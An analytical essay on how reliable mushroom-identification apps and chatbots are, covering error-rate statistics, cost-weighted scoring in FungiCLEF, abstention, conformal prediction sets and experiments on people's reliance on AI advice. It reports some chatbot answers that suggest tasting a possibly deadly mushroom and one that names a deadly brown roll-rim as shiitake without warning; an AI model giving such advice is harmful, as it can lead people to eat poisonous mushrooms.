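A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make them later. If its true error rate is *r*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

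To establish an error rate below 1 in 75,000, a tool would have to give 225,000 "edible" verdicts, none of them for a deadly mushroom. One error would raise the requirement to about 356,000. The finds would also have to be representative of what foragers pick, and twenty photographs of the same mushroom would not count as twenty trials. If experts checked 100 finds every day, 225,000 would take more than six years.

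The next table shows the best that some actual tests could have established, had every answer been a correct "edible" verdict.

| Test | Size | Lowest rate it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Three apps in Victoria | 78 specimens | 1 in 26 |
| Twelve apps and chatbots, 2026 | about 100 photographs | 1 in 33 |
| Quesma's test of chatbots | 1,040 photographs | 1 in 350 |
| FungiCLEF 2023, final test | 45,021 finds | 1 in 15,000 |

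Even a perfect score on 1,040 photographs would not have ruled out a risk more than 200 times the threshold. All of these tests found errors, so the real limits are worse.

Testing only deadly mushrooms would take fewer trials, provided the tester knew how common they are among foragers' finds. Suppose 2% of finds are deadly and the tool recognises 90% of edible mushrooms as edible. Its "edible" labels then meet the threshold if it mislabels fewer than about 1 in 1,700 deadly mushrooms as edible, which could be shown by testing it on about 5,100 deadly finds without an error. If 20% of finds are deadly, the test would need about 62,500 deadly finds. A large research project could manage the smaller test, but whether the tool met the threshold would depend on the share of finds that are deadly, which is hard to measure. The test would also need enough specimens of each deadly species, because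 a tool that reliably recognises death caps may still miss funeral bells.

### Scoring mistakes by their cost

Researchers can build unequal losses into a classifier, a method called cost-sensitive classification. The FungiCLEF competition began to reward this in 2023. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, set these costs:

| | Named as an edible species | Named as a poisonous species |
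|---|---|---|
| Edible mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 100 | 0 |

A cost matrix assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. One mushroom-identification competition used a matrix with no penalty for confusing two edible species, but counted wrong names in a separate score. In 2024 the organisers ranked the teams by the sum of the two scores.

The cost matrix changes which answer is best. If the probability of poison is *p*, naming an edible species has an expected cost of 100*p* and naming a poisonous one has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the edible name is better only if *p* is below 1/101. This is the action threshold again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 100. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to field mushroom and 0.05 to death cap. Answering "field mushroom" has an expected cost of 5 and answering "death cap" has an expected cost of 0.95, so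 the classifier should answer "death cap" even though that answer is probably wrong.

For someone planning dinner, the penalty for calling a poisonous mushroom edible should be 75,000 times the penalty for calling an edible one poisonous. The organisers set it at 100 times for their benchmark and give no medical or economic basis for that figure. A classifier that follows their penalties perfectly may still call a mushroom edible when its chance of being poisonous is almost 1%.

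*Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* (Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, 2024) describes the entry that won in 2024. After the network scores the species, the system moves the highest-scoring poisonous one to the top of the list if its score is more than a set fraction of the top score. On the validation data, a fraction of one-tenth cut the average poison cost from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of wrong species names rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%. Lowering the fraction to one-twentieth made both results slightly worse, because the system then called too many edible mushrooms poisonous. The winning entry used one-thirteenth.

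The rule would still be far too lenient for a forager. If field mushroom scores 0.90 and death cap 0.06, the death cap's score is just under one-thirteenth of the field mushroom's, so the answer remains "field mushroom". The rule also compares single species, so it can miss a danger spread over several. *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this second problem by merging all 49 poisonous species into one class. Its system treats a mushroom as poisonous whenever that class scores above 0.01, almost exactly the 1/101 that the cost matrix implies. A second network then identifies the poisonous species.

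Tan and colleagues also changed the training, which ordinarily treats all wrong species alike. They added a penalty equal to the expected cost of the network's scores, so the network learns to give edible species lower scores when the mushroom is poisonous. This training cut the poison cost on their validation data from 0.48 to 0.29, and adding the 0.01 threshold cut it to 0.12. The share of wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 39.5%.

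A more accurate classifier can be more dangerous. In *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024) compared their best system with the winning entry on the competition's public test set. Their system named more of the finds correctly (79% against 71%) but had a higher poison cost (0.165 against 0.070).

Even the systems built for this task fall far short of the threshold. The best team's system in 2023 classified 5.31% of the poisonous finds as edible and 2.05% of the edible finds as poisonous. (One sentence in the overview swaps the two rates, but the detailed results and the cost scores support the figures given here.) The team's cost score implies that about 2.5% of the finds were poisonous. From these figures, about one in 720 of the mushrooms classified as edible was poisonous, roughly 100 times the risk that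 the threshold allows for a deadly species. That risk barely meets the most lenient row of the earlier table.

The comparison makes the system look a little more dangerous than it is, because not every poisonous species is deadly. The competition's scoring also treats the answer "unknown species" as edible, as Wolf and colleagues point out, whereas a sensible forager would not eat a mushroom they couldn't identify.

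In Picek and colleagues' 2024 results, the lowest poison cost was 0.072, which means at most 7.2 poisonous mushrooms were classified as edible per 10,000 finds, or about 1 in 1,400. The competition has since moved away from this problem. In 2025, Janouskova and colleagues ranked teams by whether the right species was among five guesses. LifeCLEF, the competition's parent project, lists no fungi challenge for 2026.

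### Many meals

Someone who eats wild mushrooms regularly takes the risk again with each meal. If each meal carries an independent risk *p* of poisoning, the chance of at least one poisoning in *n* meals is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes ten meals a year and covers periods of one year and 40 years.

| Risk per meal | 10 meals | 400 meals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 31 | 28% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 370 | 2.7% | 66% |
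| 1 in 30,000 | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 75,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Enjoyment accumulates over many meals just as risk does, so accumulated risk is not a reason to lower the threshold. At a risk of 1 in 75,000 per meal, a lifetime of 400 meals brings $8,000 of enjoyment and an expected loss of $8,000.

Personal experience is a poor guide to an identification app's reliability. A forager who faces a 1 in 370 risk of poisoning per meal has an 87% chance of eating 50 meals without being poisoned, and might well conclude that the app is reliable. By the rule of three, 50 safe meals show only that the risk per meal is probably below 6%. They show even less if the forager picked the same easily identified species every time.

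An app's maker faces the combined risk of all its users. If they eat a million meals on the app's advice, a poisoning risk of 1 in 75,000 per meal means about 13 poisonings and one or two deaths, while a risk of 1 in 370 means about 2,700 poisonings and 270 deaths.

### When another check is worth the trouble

Another check is worth making only if its result could change what the forager does. Decision theorists call the expected gain from such a check the value of information. In the safer place from the earlier example, where 2% of finds were deadly, the app's "edible" verdict left a risk of about 1 in 370, so the forager should throw the mushroom away. A dark spore print would lower the risk to about 1 in 364,000, and eating would then bring $20 minus an expected loss of $4. Nearly all the prints would be dark, so taking one is worth about $16 per find before counting the forager's time.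 Kearsley values an hour of free time at $20.27, so ten minutes spent on the print would cost about $3.

In the other place, where 20% of finds were deadly, a dark print lowered the risk only to 1 in 30,000. This is still above the threshold, so the forager should discard the mushroom whatever the print shows, and a print alone is not worth taking. A print is useful when combined with a search for the sac at the base of the stem. If the forager would miss the sac on one deadly mushroom in five, a dark print and no sac lower the risk to about 1 in 150,000. Both calculations assume that the checks fail independently of each other and of the app.

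The check is worth far more to someone who would otherwise eat the mushroom relying only on the app, as people in the reported poisonings did. At a risk of 1 in 370, eating it has an expected loss of about $4,000. Throwing the mushroom away avoids the same loss and forfeits only the $20 meal.

### "Only when 100% certain"

Foragers don't usually calculate thresholds. Langdon Cook's *Foraging's Golden Rule* gives the common advice to eat only what one can identify with 100 percent certainty. Taken literally, this rule would forbid eating anything foraged, because the chance of error is never exactly zero. Even an expert who uses a spore print and a microscope could mix up two baskets.

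As a policy, the rule makes more sense. People can't feel the difference between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100,000, so a forager who tried to weigh the odds in the forest would mostly be guessing, and would be tempted to guess low because they want to eat the mushroom. Under the rule, foragers leave the mushroom if they have any doubt. The rule also steers people towards species that are hard to confuse. Cook recommends starting with chanterelles, porcini and morels, and learning them from real specimens with an expert instead of from pictures.

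The rule's weakness is that people can feel certain and be wrong. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the Californian patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. David Campbell, an expert on eating wild mushrooms, says in the Los Angeles Times' *'Largest outbreak that we've seen in California.'* (2026) that such foragers had a "false sense of security". They could have followed the rule and still eaten a death cap.

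An app that shows one name and no alternatives can create the same feeling of certainty. A safer version of the rule would require foragers, before they consider themselves certain, to know which deadly species in the region look similar and to have checked the actual mushroom for features that rule out each one. A forager who has only a photograph and a name has not met that condition, however sure they feel.

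### Do apps face a stricter standard?

It can seem unfair to demand 225,000 trials without an error from an app, especially one that names more species correctly than most people can. People drive to the forest, eat in restaurants and accept mushrooms from a neighbour without asking for such a record, and nobody has tested neighbours or field guides in this way.

The threshold is no stricter than the standards people apply elsewhere. It is based on nearly the same value of a life that the US Department of Transportation uses for road safety, and it applies to every source of advice. If one in 370 mushrooms that a neighbour calls edible is deadly, nobody should eat the neighbour's mushrooms either. Anyone who rejects an app because of this risk but accepts the same risk from a friend is being inconsistent, and should be more careful with the friend's advice.

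Experienced pickers also seem to meet the standard. More than 40% of Finnish adults pick mushrooms each year, and nine people died of mushroom poisoning in Finland between 1969 and 2017. If Finland had an average of four million adults over that period and the share of pickers stayed the same, a picker's risk of dying in a given year was roughly one in nine million. Even if each picker ate only one meal of wild mushrooms a year, the risk of death per meal would be less than a tenth of the 1 in 750,000 that the threshold allows. This rough estimate reflects the Finnish habit of picking a few familiar species as much as it reflects skill. An app that named only such species might achieve a similar record, but current apps will try to name almost anything.

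Another reason to test an app more than a careful forager is that its record on representative finds has to supply nearly all the evidence for its verdicts. A forager who trusts a dark spore print relies on their own past meals and on what mycologists know about the spores of field mushrooms and death caps, which explains why the check works. A neural network's "edible" verdict has no comparable explanation that a user could examine.

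Some official advice is stricter than the threshold. The California Department of Public Health urged everyone not to pick or eat wild mushrooms during the outbreak. An expert who can identify local species reliably would give up safe meals by following this advice. But the department can't tell which of its readers are experts, and many of the people poisoned had believed they knew what they were picking.

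## Systems that decline to answer or ask for more

When its evidence is weak, an identification app can refuse to name a mushroom, list several possible species, or request another photograph. Refusing, which researchers call abstention, lowers the error rate among the names the app does give. It works poorly against mistakes the network makes with high confidence, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

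### When refusing is the better answer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for deciding when to refuse. In the form that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives, a classifier should refuse whenever the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of refusing. If a wrong name costs 1 and a refusal costs *r*, the classifier should name the most probable species only when

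probability of that species > 1 − *r*

With *r* = 0.2, it names a mushroom only if it is more than 80% sure.

Unequal error costs change the rule for when an app should refuse to answer. FungiCLEF assigns a cost of 100 to calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 to the reverse. If refusing costs 0.5, the app should answer "edible" when the probability of poison is below 0.005, answer "poisonous" when it is above 0.5, and refuse in between. It would therefore refuse to classify a mushroom with a 5% chance of being a death cap, which an app without the option to refuse would call a death cap.

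The cost of a refusal depends on what the user does next. If a user who gets no answer spends ten minutes on a reliable check, the refusal costs about $3 of their time. In that case, if eating a death cap carries an expected loss of $1.5 million, the app should say "edible" only when the chance that the mushroom is a death cap is below 1 in 500,000. This is stricter than the forager's own threshold of 1 in 75,000, which assumed that the alternative to eating the mushroom was throwing it away.

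Researchers describe a system that can decline to answer by its coverage, the share of photographs in which it names the mushroom, and its selective risk, the share of those names that are wrong. The table shows an imaginary app that receives 1,000 photographs and gives a name only when its confidence score reaches the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Left unnamed | Wrong names | Selective risk | False-edible errors |
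|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 300 | 30% | 20 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 200 | 160 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 450 | 55 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 30% | 700 | 12 | 4% | 6 |

### Confident mistakes

The highest cut-off in the table removes 288 of the 300 wrong names but only 14 of the 20 false-edible errors. Of the names that the user still sees, 2% are false-edible errors, the same share as with no cut-off. This happens because some poisonous mushrooms in the example look just like edible ones, so the imaginary app gives them high scores. If it scores a splendid webcap at 0.97 for chanterelle, only a cut-off above 0.97 will stop the error, and that would also leave most real chanterelles unnamed.

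When Ferdous tested a small model on darkened photographs of food, its average confidence was 0.87, but it was right only 22% of the time. Declining to answer whenever confidence fell below 0.8 would probably have let most of its wrong answers through.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is the best rule only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. It proposes a separate cut-off for each class, which did better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. A mushroom app could require a higher score for "field mushroom", which has deadly look-alikes, than for an edible species that has none. To set that cut-off, though, its maker would need many photographs of the deadly species that the network confuses with field mushrooms.

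### Cut-offs in a working app

The plant app Flora Incognita gives no name when the score is below 0.2 and several names when it is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to a personal communication cited in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*.

The lower cut-off, 0.2, excluded only 209 of the 5,291 images in that study, or 4%. The app's top name was right for 79.2% of the rest, so about 1,050 images still had a wrong top name. Even if the top name was wrong for all 209 excluded images, leaving them out raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. Wrong names tended to have lower scores than right ones, so a higher cut-off would have removed more of them.

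These cut-offs may suit a botanist, but they would be far too lenient for someone planning a meal. If a mushroom app used them and scored field mushroom at 0.72 and death cap at 0.28, it would show only "field mushroom".

An app can also give a less specific answer, such as the genus instead of the species. Flora Incognita named the right genus in 88.4% of cases, and in 61.5% of images of seven species it had not been trained on. For mushrooms, the genus is a useful warning if it is *Amanita*, but *Agaricus* includes both the edible field mushroom and the poisonous yellow stainer.

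### Naming a set of species

Conformal prediction is a method that produces a set of species instead of one name, and builds the sets so that they contain the true species at a chosen rate. Suppose an app maker wants sets that contain it 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 photographs of known species that the network has not trained on.
2. For each photograph, take the score that the network gave the true species and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the network gave the right answer little support.
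3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For each new photograph, list every species whose result is 0.92 or less, which means every species with a score of at least 0.08.

If a new photograph scores 0.70 for field mushroom, 0.14 for horse mushroom, 0.09 for death cap, 0.04 for yellow stainer and 0.03 for destroying angel, the set contains the first three. For *n* photographs and an allowed miss rate of *α*, step 3 takes the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

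The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the result for its true species is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. The scores do not need to be calibrated. A poor network produces longer lists, but they still contain the true species nine times in ten. The argument fails if the photographs come from different sources, for example if the 99 came from an atlas of well-lit photographs and the new one was taken by a forager at dusk.

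### An average over species

The share of sets that contain the true species is the inclusion rate. (Papers on conformal prediction call it "coverage", the same word that others use for the share of photographs that get a name.) The usual guarantee applies to the average over all photographs:

overall inclusion rate = sum over species of (share of photographs × inclusion rate for that species)

If one photograph in 200 shows a death cap, the sets could omit the death cap for all of those photographs and the overall rate would drop by only half a percentage point.

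Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured this problem on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a target of 90%:

| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species included less than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Scores adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |

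The counts in the last column are rough, because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs.

To guarantee the rate for each species, the maker repeats the four steps for every species, using only photographs of that species. This requires at least nine photographs per species for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the guarantee holds only if the app includes that species in every set. Hundreds of rare plants therefore appeared in set after set, which explains why the sets averaged 780 species, more than any forager could check.

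Having a few more photographs than the minimum doesn't solve the problem, because the cut-off then depends on one or two of them. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes such cut-offs as very noisy and the resulting sets as often far too large. On the same plant photographs, *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that separate cut-offs still missed the target for some species. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues group species with similar score distributions and calculate one cut-off per group. But the rarest species have too few photographs to be assigned to a group, so they get the common cut-off.

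The rarity adjustment in the table divides each score by the species' share of the training photographs. If death caps make up 0.2% of those photographs, a score of 0.02 becomes 10. If field mushrooms make up 3%, a score of 0.90 becomes 30. The maker can then multiply the result by a weight for species that matter more. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon did this for 33 threatened plants, with weights of up to 1,000. The sets included the threatened plants more often and grew only slightly, with no visible effect on the other species. Weighting deadly species in a mushroom app could make it less likely to omit a death cap, but would not guarantee any particular omission rate.

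### Eating only if every member is edible

A forager with a set of possible species could make it a rule to leave the mushroom if any of them is poisonous. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that a general version of this rule is best for a risk-averse person who knows only the set and how often such sets include the true species. For each action, the person finds the worst outcome that any member of the set would produce, then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With field mushroom, horse mushroom and death cap in the set, the worst result of eating is death and the worst result of leaving the mushroom is a lost meal. If the set contained only the two edible species, eating would be the better choice.

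In this proof, a "risk-averse" person wants the best outcome they can count on with probability 1 − *α*, and disregards how bad the remaining cases are. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) adds that such a person loses nothing by working from a well-chosen set instead of the full probabilities. That isn't true of a forager, because the disregarded cases may include death. The rule permits the meal even if an all-edible set has a 10% chance of missing the true species.

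The rule can also be too strict. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that prediction sets don't show how large a risk is. The death cap is listed the same way whether its probability is 9% or one in a million.

The app would need a much lower miss rate for deadly species before the rule was safe enough for eating. The forager's threshold allowed an app to call only about 1 in 1,700 deadly mushrooms edible when 2% of finds are deadly. Guaranteeing that rate separately for each deadly species takes at least 1,699 photographs of each. With exactly 1,699 photographs of death caps, the app must list the death cap whenever a new photograph's death-cap score is at least as high as the lowest score in that set. One blurred photograph with a score near zero could therefore put the death cap on almost every list, and the forager would eat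 almost nothing. An app could reduce this problem by refusing to classify a mushroom until it has a clear photograph of the dug-up base of the stem, and by using only such photographs to set its cut-off.

Three details affect how safe the rule is in practice:

- A set that omits the true species may still contain another poisonous one. If the app lists "destroying angel" for a death cap, the forager leaves it, so the danger is lower than the miss rate suggests.
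- A set can be empty if no species reaches the cut-off. An empty set contains no poisonous species, so the app must treat it as a refusal and not as permission to eat.
- The set can never contain a species that the network doesn't know. *FungiTastic* includes a scoring scheme with a higher penalty for failing to recognise that a photograph shows a new species, but the guarantee itself does not cover such photographs.

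### What chatbots do when they can answer freely

Quesma's first test made each chatbot return only five Latin names, which left no room for doubt or warnings. In a September 2026 follow-up, its author showed nine newer models 360 photographs of the 19 poisonous species with the question "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer in any form.

The models did not recognise more species this way. Most scored about the same as before, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 36% to 28% and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, fell from 54% to 32%. Some of the drop may reflect caution, since an answer that gives only the genus doesn't name the right species. Astra's 54% is also its score on the full set of 55 species, including edible ones, so its two scores may not be comparable.

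Only one of 3,240 answers gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible species without any warning. In that answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can be deadly, as a shiitake. Many other answers also named an edible species, but they included advice not to eat the mushroom.

Quesma also counted how often each model requested more evidence, such as a picture of the underside or a spore print. If a request counts as a refusal, these figures give a rough coverage and selective risk for each model, shown in the last two columns of the table. The calculation assumes that Quesma counted every answer without the correct species as wrong.

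| Model | Correct species | Requests evidence when right | Requests evidence when wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% | 50% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% | 15% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

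Quesma's author calls Astra wiser than Gemini, although Gemini recognises far more species. He reasons that an experienced mycologist declines to decide from a single photograph, and Astra asked for more evidence every time its guess was wrong. Gemini did not ask for more evidence in about one in five of its wrong answers.

The calculation supports him only in part. Astra's perfect record covers about 14 photographs, too few to rule out an error rate of one in five. GLM-5.3 Flash, a much cheaper model, classified about 50 photographs without requesting more evidence and apparently made no mistakes on them. Astra requested more evidence for 96% of photographs, so it was mostly following a fixed policy of asking. That policy is good for mushrooms, but it doesn't require the model to distinguish its weak guesses from its strong ones.

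Every mushroom in the test was poisonous, so the test can't show how often the models request more evidence about edible mushrooms, or how safe it would be to eat a mushroom that a model called edible without requesting more.

Some of the advice was risky. For a photograph of a death cap from above, most of the nine models suggested a brittlegill, a group that includes edible species. Several answers included a sensible request for a view of the base, where the sac would show. But four mentioned tasting a small piece, a common way to tell brittlegills apart that is unwise if the mushroom might be a death cap.

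### Whether more photographs help

In the Alberta plant study, averaging the scores from two to eight pictures of the same plant raised iNaturalist's accuracy from 66.5% to 72.5% and Flora Incognita's from 79.2% to 80.9%. Flora Incognita did better on 56 species but worse on 22. The extra pictures also took time. The photographers needed about 69 minutes for each small plot, while the experts estimated 10 to 20 minutes for their own surveys.

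Averaging scores across photographs is a poor way to detect a poisonous mushroom, because one photograph may contain all the important evidence. Suppose three pictures of a mushroom give death cap scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, and a fourth, which shows the sac at the base, gives 0.90. The average is only 0.275. A safer app would use the highest score to decide whether to warn the user. This would produce more false alarms, but a false alarm only means that someone doesn't eat an edible mushroom.

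Using the highest score would also stop users from getting round a refusal by submitting more photographs. If each new photograph of a poisonous mushroom had an independent 10% chance of being given the name of an edible species, a user who submitted five would have a 41% chance of seeing such a name at least once.

### Always showing the dangerous look-alike

An app can show the deadly look-alike every time it names an edible species. A user who reads "chanterelle" would also see the splendid webcap and instructions for telling the two apart. Because this warning doesn't depend on the network's score, it still appears when a wrong answer scores high enough to pass a cut-off.

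A warning that names a distinguishing feature also gives the user something to check, which a general one such as "Photo identification is unreliable" does not. In Quesma's follow-up, one answer about fool's funnel gave its spore print as white or pale cream and that of the miller, an edible look-alike, as pinkish. Someone who took a spore print could have found out which of the two they had.

App makers would have to choose the look-alikes carefully. A field guide's list for shiitake might well leave out the brown roll-rim because few people would confuse the two, but Gemini did. The app should therefore also show any poisonous species that its own network has mistaken for the edible one in tests. In Quesma's first test, for example, chatbots mistook funeral bells for velvet shanks and fatal dapperlings for fairy ring champignons. For some white mushrooms, the list might be so long that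 the app would do better to refuse to answer.

### The cost of constant warnings and frequent refusals

A warning that appears with every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the mushroom is poisonous. If an app warned about all poisonous mushrooms and only one edible mushroom in ten, a warning would multiply those odds by ten. A beginner can still learn from a constant warning that photographs are not enough, but a regular user has already read it many times, including when the mushrooms turned out to be fine.

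The evidence that people ignore such warnings is thin. In the ink cap case, the user ate the mushrooms even though, according to Doubao's parent company, the answer came with a warning. This is a single case, and the company describing it has an interest in it. It shows that a warning can fail, but it doesn't show how often warnings fail or whether repetition was the cause.

There is even less evidence that people abandon a cautious source for one that gives an answer. The man in Nara first tried a botanical garden and turned to an AI tool when the garden's staff were unavailable. He might have done the same if an app had refused to answer.

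Even if only a moderate share of users respond to a refusal by switching to a less cautious app, much of the benefit is lost. Suppose an app gives 24 of 200 deadly mushrooms the names of edible species, and a stricter version refuses to name 22 of those 24. If every user accepted the refusal, two of these errors would remain. If half the refused users then asked the original version, 13 would remain. A refusal that comes with instructions for photographing the base of the stem, or for finding a mushroom inspector, gives users less reason to look for another app.

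## How people decide whether to follow the system's advice

In experiments, people often accept an AI system's wrong answers, and those who know little about the subject are poor at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Others stop using a useful system after seeing it fail. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires some way to tell good advice from bad.

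### The mushroom-picking experiments

To study this question, a team of computer scientists and psychologists in Linz, Austria, invented an app called Forestly and recruited 410 people for a virtual mushroom hunt. The participants had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) describes this first experiment.

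*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, reports that each participant saw photographs of mushrooms along with Forestly's results: a ranking of likely species with percentages, the edibility of each species, and an overall edibility score. A real neural network produced the results. The team chose only species with known look-alikes, and included photographs that the network got right and some that it got wrong. For each photograph, participants judged whether the mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it, and rated their trust in the app. Herold (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance*, seminar slides summarising the experiment, gives the network's accuracy as 71% and says the team intended this.

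Half the participants also saw two kinds of explanation for each result. One showed the nearest neighbours, which are the labelled photographs that the network rated most similar to the new one. The other, called Grad-CAM, was a map of the parts of the new photograph that most influenced the result. Separately, half the participants received a short lesson on how the AI worked, so there were four groups: explanations only, lesson only, both, and neither.

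Participants who saw explanations made more correct decisions. The general lesson had no measurable effect, possibly because it didn't tell users which particular answers were wrong. Prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI made no measurable difference either.

Leichtmann and colleagues also report that explanations led to more appropriate trust. According to Herold, participants without explanations trusted the app more, and those who trusted it more did worse at classifying mushrooms. The app was wrong almost three times in ten, so it was reasonable to trust it less. But the link between trust and poor results is only a correlation. People who trusted the app more may have followed more of its wrong advice, or careless people may have both trusted the app more and made more mistakes of their own.

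The second experiment took place in an artificial indoor forest at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. Visitors walked through it with a tablet, looking for ten model mushrooms. When they scanned the code on a model, the tablet showed a photograph and Forestly's results. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, analysed data from 328 of the 466 visitors. They left out people who had played together, such as parents with children, and some visitors ran out of time.

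Visitors who saw explanations were again better at judging edibility and deciding what to pick, but this time the explanations had no significant effect on trust. People's decisions can evidently improve without a clear change in the trust they report, so surveying trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Research on medical AI relies heavily on such reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, of which 28 found that people reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, and 11 documented a favourable change in behaviour.

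In the third experiment, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*) compared three kinds of explanation by dividing 501 online participants into four groups. One group saw nearest neighbours (similar photographs), one saw Grad-CAM maps, one saw a new type of map that linked parts of the picture to concepts related to mushrooms, and one saw no explanation. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. Festival visitors had already told the team that they mostly looked at the similar photographs, and many seemed to find the Grad-CAM maps hard to understand.

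### What a game without poison can show

These experiments are good evidence that explanations can change decisions. The groups saw the same mushrooms and the same results, and the benefit appeared both online and at the festival. But the experiments can't show how often real foragers eat a mushroom because an app misnamed it.

One reason is that players can reasonably accept far more risk than foragers. The worst outcome in the game was a final screen with a poisonous stew, so a player might sensibly pick a mushroom with a 10% chance of being poisonous. A forager should leave a possibly deadly mushroom at any risk above about 1 in 75,000. If an explanation raises a player's estimate of the risk from 5% to 60%, the player may make a better decision in the game, but a forager should leave the mushroom at either figure.

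Forestly showed all participants, including those who got no explanations, several possible species, their percentages and an overall edibility score. Many real apps show only one name, so the benefit of explanations might be larger or smaller for their users.

The participants could examine only what the tablet or computer showed. They couldn't dig up the base of the stem or take a spore print, which may be why knowing about mushrooms didn't help them. Such knowledge might still help in a real forest. Leaving out groups at the festival also removed a common feature of real foraging, in which one family member may accept the app's answer and another may object, as William Hickman's wife did.

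### When explanations help and when they only persuade

While choosing the photographs, the Linz team noticed that some explanations made the app's answer look sensible and others made it look suspicious. A Grad-CAM map might highlight only the background, for example, which suggests that the network had not used the mushroom at all. An explanation of either type can accompany a right or a wrong answer:

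| | The app is right | The app is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation looks sensible** | The user follows good advice | The user follows bad advice |
| **The explanation looks suspicious** | The user may reject good advice | The user may notice the mistake |

Humer and colleagues found that explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to trust a right answer or doubt a wrong one. Showing nearest neighbours, or similar pictures, did much better than the other displays on two photographs where the app was wrong and the similar pictures looked suspicious. Two photographs are a small sample, but the result fits how this explanation works. If the app calls a mushroom a chanterelle and the similar pictures look quite different from the mushroom in the basket, even a beginner can see that something is wrong.

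Dangerous look-alikes are the hardest case for this method. If a network mistakes a splendid webcap for a chanterelle because the two look alike, the nearest neighbours shown to the user will probably be chanterelles that look like the webcap. The user compares the pictures, sees a good match and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Nearest neighbours should therefore help users catch a network's odd mistakes more often than mistakes that would also fool a person.

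Interviews with ordinary users suggest that similar pictures can persuade people to trust a system. In *EUCA* (2021), a participant shown an AI system for identifying birds said that typical examples made them trust it more, because it seemed good at picking up differences. Another participant, discussing a medical system, said that seeing how an AI reached its decision would not help them judge it, because they lacked medical knowledge. A novice forager could likewise be unable to judge a description of gills and spores.

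Explanations are more useful when checking one takes less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes five studies that used mazes to examine how people weigh this effort against its benefits. Finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. A forager can check the claim "the stem has no sac at its base" by digging, although this rules out a death cap only if they examine the base carefully. An explanation such as "the overall shape and colour match a field mushroom" gives them nothing new to check.

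The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, another review, cites some work in which explanations made people accept advice whether or not it was right, and other work in which explanations reduced overreliance. It adds that the effect depends on the user's knowledge of the subject. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* also describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting better decisions and others reporting little effect or harm.

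### People and AI compared with either alone

An app that is wrong three times in ten might still be useful if its users caught most of the mistakes. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to examine how often people and AI work together successfully. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

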